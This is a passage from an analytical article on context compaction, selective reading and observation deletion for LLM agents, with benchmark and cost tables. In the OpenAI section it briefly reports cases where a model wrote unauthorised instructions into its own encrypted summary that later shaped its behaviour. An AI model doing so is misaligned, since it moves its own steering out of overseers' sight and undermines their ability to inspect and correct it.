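3. The harness starts a new conversation with the same instructions, the original task and the note. Any files the agent has changed stay as they are.

The table shows the results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

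| Total limit per call | Opus 4.5 solved | GPT-5.6 Sol solved | Compactions per task, Opus | Compactions per task, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full history) | 70.0% | 84.4% | 0 | 0 |
| 48,000 tokens | 73.6% | 88.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 32,000 | 72.0% | 85.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 24,000 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 16,000 | 68.8% | 84.6% | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Opus gained 4.8 points at the 24,000-token limit and lost 1.2 at 16,000. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2 points, so most of the differences could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at 48,000 tokens, a threshold most of its runs never reached, so its gain there must have come from the minority of longer runs or from luck.

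Most of the full histories were short. The median run ended at 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the longest reached 200,000 and 173,000. A limit of 24,000 tokens therefore had little effect on half of GPT's runs. The paper gives no separate scores for the longest runs, where a long window should matter most.

Compaction also keeps total input from growing with the square of the number of calls. Over the 500 tasks, Opus reread 127 million cached tokens at the tightest limit and 420 million with full histories.

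Results on the other five agent benchmarks were similar, except on FRAMES. The table gives the range of scores across all the limits tested.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Opus, full history | Opus, compaction | GPT, full history | GPT, compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 66.3% | 64.3–68.0% | 79.3% | 77.7–80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 47.2% | 48.3–52.8% | 87.6% | 85.4–88.8% |
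| FRAMES (questions across Wikipedia articles) | 824 | 81.0% | 77.3–79.7% | 90.2% | 86.9–88.7% |
| BFCLv3 (tool use over several turns) | 200 | 62.0% | 61.5–64.0% | 39.5% | 39.0–39.5% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 184 | 79.3% | 78.2–79.3% | 73.9% | 73.9–77.2% |

The limit went as low as 8,000 tokens on τ²-bench, where Opus lost half a point and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

### One action per context

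Belcak and colleagues then compacted after every command. Each conversation contained the task and the current note. The agent took one action, saw the result and updated the note, then the harness discarded the conversation.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Best compaction setting | One action per context | Longest context, full history | Longest context, one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
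| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 74.8% | 70.2% | 200,000 | 16,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 52.8% | 51.8% | 130,000 | 19,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 88.8% | 82.4% | 173,000 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 88.8% | 84.3% | 133,000 | 37,000 |

The column of best settings slightly overstates performance, because the researchers picked each setting after seeing its score. The single-action scores weren't selected this way, and they are still within about 3 points of the full-history scores or better. In a typical task the context never exceeded 9,000 tokens. The method makes the model write a new note after every command, and the paper gives no costs for it. The paper proposes training models to work this way from the start.

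### What a good note contains

Ordinary summaries worked worse. They tend to give every fact equal weight and to dwell on whatever the history repeats, whether or not the agent still needs it. The best notes were briefs for the remaining work, and contained:

- the task, word for word or nearly so
- what the agent is doing now and plans to do next
- whatever the remaining work depends on, including a step-by-step plan, the conditions for calling the task complete, and relevant facts or file locations

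In their prompt, the researchers also ask for failed approaches, so that the agent doesn't retry them, and for a command that retrieves any important output the harness truncated.

A note is harder to write when a person is steering the agent, because the note has to keep facts that matter only if that person asks about them later. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that coding agents often lose crucial information or user preferences after a compaction. Their coding tests had no person giving feedback, so the tests are weaker evidence for interactive work.

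### Selective reading of long documents

For the other seven benchmarks, the harness stored the input as text files. The agent's instructions were to search for the names and claims in the question and read short passages around the matches, at most 8,000 characters at a time. In the comparison runs, according to the paper, the model received the entire input. The selective readers below had a limit of 16,000 tokens, except on the needle test, where it was 48,000.

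| Benchmark | Opus, full input | Opus, selective | GPT, full input | GPT, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (varied documents) | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG (reports, legal cases, papers) | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| RULER, 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| BABILong, 64,000 to 1 million tokens | 67.1% | 92.0% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
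| Needle test, 16,000 to 500,000 tokens | 60.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Counting-Stars, all 32 numbers right | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |

The biggest gains probably come more from a weak baseline than from selective reading. None of the RULER inputs fit in Opus's context window. They fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it scored only 65.5%. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) gave the older GPT-5.4 whole RULER documents of 320,000 tokens, and it scored 95.4%.

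A likely reason is that the harness dropped most of the text before it reached the model. BABILong's 550 questions come at five lengths. If the questions are spread evenly and each length is double the previous one, the full inputs total about 216 million tokens, but GPT-5.6 Sol's supposedly full inputs totaled 69 million.

AA-LCR is better evidence because its inputs average about 100,000 tokens and fit in both models' context windows. Opus gained 19 points from reading selectively, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained one point, or one question. But the models also wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when they read selectively, including any reasoning, and fewer than 500 when they were given the full input. On LongBench Pro, reasoning before answering had raised Claude Sonnet 4's score by nearly 14 points, so reasoning could explain much of Opus's gain.

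Both agents compared on LongBench v2 apparently read the input in pieces. In the full-input runs, Opus processed only about 35,000 new tokens per question and 15 times as many cached ones, as an agent does when it makes many calls. The near-tie therefore shows mainly that compaction did no harm.

Selective reading still worked well in absolute terms. On LongBench v2 and LOONG, most of Opus's conversations stayed about the same length however long the documents were, and it rarely had to compact. Most of these questions depend on a small part of the text.

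### Tasks that need every line

OOLONG tests the opposite kind of question. Its synthetic version joins items from ten classification datasets into one long document, with questions about totals, particular users or dates. The model has to classify the items before it can count them. An agent could count RULER's repeated words with an ordinary program, but it couldn't find every sarcastic message in a chat log with a keyword search.

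Sandlund trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to answer such questions with only 8,000 tokens per agent. The model had two tools, one that reads a chosen stretch of the document and one that starts a copy of the model on a smaller task. For a counting question, the first agent splits the document in half and gives each half to a copy with instructions on what to count. The copies split their parts again until each part is short enough to read. The agents at the bottom count, and the others add up the results. If the order of events matters, each agent instead reads the next stretch, updates a running record and passes it on.

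| OOLONG document length | GPT-5.4, whole document | Trained Qwen, 8,000 tokens per agent | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 71.8% | 60.6% | 22.6% |
| 20,000 | 66.6% | 54.0% | 22.5% |
| 40,000 | 60.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| 80,000 | 53.9% | 56.1% | 18.1% |
| 160,000 | 55.6% | 46.4% | 19.1% |
| 320,000 | 47.9% | 47.0% | 16.1% |

Sandlund concludes that the small model is as strong as GPT-5.4 on documents longer than 40,000 tokens. The test had only 30 questions at each length, so a ten-point gap in either direction could be chance. GPT-5.4's own decline is clearer, because it lost a third of its score between the shortest and longest documents. A window large enough for the whole text therefore did not guarantee an accurate count.

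This result supports only the claim that no single call needs to contain the entire document. It doesn't support selective reading, because the agents together read all of it.

Splitting the work among agents can also lower accuracy. On RULER at 320,000 tokens, the trained model scored 85.8%, almost ten points below GPT-5.4. It found every needle, but its score for naming the ten most common words fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18%, because the agents discarded some of the counts when they combined them. Its score for following chains of variables fell from 100% to 64%.

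Models without this training used the tools badly. Some passed the original question unchanged to a copy of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 divided documents sensibly but started so many copies of itself that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still overcounted.

### What compaction loses

FRAMES is the clearest case against compaction in the main study. Its questions combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, which the agent has to find and open. Both models did worse with compaction at all four limits, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Each loss is small, but eight losses out of eight are unlikely to be chance. When the agent writes a note, it doesn't always know which details from the first article it will need after opening the fifth, so it can easily leave one out.

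Weaker models suffered more. Belcak and colleagues also ran five models with downloadable weights, compressed to fit on a desktop machine, on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Full history | 48,000 tokens | 32,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 65.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 58.0% |
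| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0% | 49.2% | 40.4% | 3.6% |

All five models lost accuracy when limited to 16,000 tokens. Qwen 3 Coder Next wrote so much at each step that it had little room left to make progress between compactions. The same model lost no accuracy on Terminal-Bench at that limit, so a builder has to test each combination of model, task and limit.

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, tested memory more directly with four tasks that need hardly any reasoning. In one, the agent has to keep certain lines word for word while removing the filler around them, and in another it updates a Sudoku board as moves arrive. The other two require exact recall of stored values and log entries. The context limit was 32,000 tokens, and the total input was up to 24 times that. With GPT-5.4, summaries lost or invented details of the lines and the board, and none of the existing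 methods was perfect on all four tasks. The researchers designed the tests to motivate their own method, in which the model edits its context as an ordinary file.

No note of fixed length can preserve everything. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly and may later have to report the result of any toss. Its note will eventually lose some of the results. To address this, they suggest saving the whole conversation to a file that the agent can search. This should work for a numbered toss, but the agent still has to know what to look for. They also concede that their results do not rule out tasks that benefit from long context.

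### What short contexts cost

Belcak and colleagues measured how much a long context adds to the cost of generating text, using three open models on Nvidia H100 chips rented at $3.85 per chip per hour. Generating a token with a 256,000-token window cost 3.6 times as much as with a 16,000-token window for GLM 5.2, 5.6 times as much for Kimi K2.6 and 7 times as much for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI don't get those savings automatically, because the list price per token is the same at 16,000 tokens as at 200,000. The study therefore gives both the bill at list prices and an estimate of what the bill would be if prices followed serving costs, falling to a fifth of the list price at 16,000 tokens.

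| SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | Opus, list price | Opus, estimate | GPT, list price | GPT, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | $420 | $420 | $168 | $168 |
| 48,000 tokens | $380 | $130 | $186 | $56 |
| 32,000 | $360 | $98 | $184 | $46 |
| 24,000 | $296 | $70 | $189 | $43 |
| 16,000 | $313 | $63 | $203 | $41 |

At list prices, compaction made Opus cheaper and GPT-5.6 Sol more expensive, although Opus also cost more on Terminal-Bench, where its total rose from $88 to $115 with the 48,000-token limit. With the 16,000-token limit, GPT reread 54 million fewer cached tokens, which saved $22. But it wrote 2.2 million more output tokens, which cost $44, and processed 3.3 million more new input tokens, which cost $13. Its total rose by $35, or 21%. Compaction can raise costs because cached input is so cheap that removing it saves little, while every note the model writes adds output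 tokens, which are billed at the highest rate.

The estimated savings, up to 8.8-fold on the agent tasks, are also generous. The estimates assume that closed models cost as much to serve at each length as open ones, and they calculate the cost of full-history runs as if those runs used the whole window. Requests in the serving tests averaged half the window's length, but half of Opus's runs on SWE-bench never exceeded 32,000 tokens.

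Selective reading saved money even at list prices, because the agent didn't read most of the text. On LOONG, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost fell from $1,090 to between $250 and $423. LongBench v2 was an exception, where the cost rose from $79 to $90.

### Deleting old observations

A harness can also shorten the history by deleting old observations and keeping the agent's commands and reasoning, as SWE-agent did in 2024. This needs no extra model call and can't introduce a false statement. Sandlund cites *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer et al., 2025) and other work as finding that deletion does about as well as summarising.

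After deletion, the agent can still see which pages and files it opened and can reopen them, but it knows only what it wrote down about their contents. After compaction, even the record of opening them may be gone. However, deletion leaves the agent's commands and reasoning in the context, so a long enough run will still fill the window.

Both methods interfere with prompt caching. Shao and colleagues calculated the effect for Qwen3.6-27B with a 20,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply. If the harness had only added 2,000 tokens at the end, the call took 1.4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. An edit in the middle of the prompt raised that fourfold, and an edit at the very start raised it almost eightfold. Deleting a lot occasionally therefore takes less computation than deleting a little at every step.

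### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic introduced automatic deletion in September 2025. Its announcement, *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, reported that deletion improved performance by 29% on an internal set of search tasks, and by 39% when the agent could also save notes to files. In a 100-turn web search test, deletion cut token use by 84%. The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores or compare deletion with compaction.

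According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the service starts deleting tool results by default when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. Developers can protect the results of particular tools and set a minimum amount to delete, so that each deletion saves enough tokens to justify invalidating the cache. An agent that can save notes gets a warning before the deletion.

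Anthropic also runs compaction on its servers in two forms, both still in beta. The developer's program can request a summary at any time, or the service can write one when the input reaches a set length. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends the first form, which can keep recent turns word for word and write the summary in the background while the agent continues.

Anthropic's *Compaction* lists a default threshold of 150,000 tokens for automatic compaction and a minimum of 50,000. The minimum is higher than every limit in Belcak and colleagues' tests. In a guide, Anthropic tells developers who want a lower threshold to trigger compaction from their own code. It also says that summaries suit some tasks poorly, such as those that require precise recall of early details or exact values for many variables. GPT-5.4's summaries failed on these kinds of tasks.

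OpenAI offers compaction on request or at a set threshold, 200,000 tokens in its example code. The result is encrypted and "not intended to be human-interpretable", according to OpenAI, so a developer can't check whether it kept an important instruction or added one. Shao and colleagues cite a September 2026 OpenAI report on cases in which a model put unauthorised instructions into its own summary that later affected its behaviour. If a harness writes its own notes in plain text, a developer can at least inspect them.

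### Whether models know how much room is left

An agent that decides when to compact its context needs to know roughly how full it is. Shao and colleagues gave three models 50 prompts of different lengths and asked how many tokens each contained. On longer prompts, the models tended to repeat certain figures, such as 9,800 or 10,400, whatever the true length. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Stating the token count partway through the prompt improved the estimates, more so the closer the statement was to the end.

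In Sandlund's trials before training, models including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read a whole document in one context even when told it wouldn't fit.

Anthropic tells some models, including Sonnet 4.6, the size of the context window at the start and the number of tokens remaining after each tool call. Newer models, from Claude Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 onward, do not receive these messages, but developers can set an explicit token budget for a task. A harness can also count the tokens before each call and compact the context at a fixed threshold, so the model never has to estimate the count.
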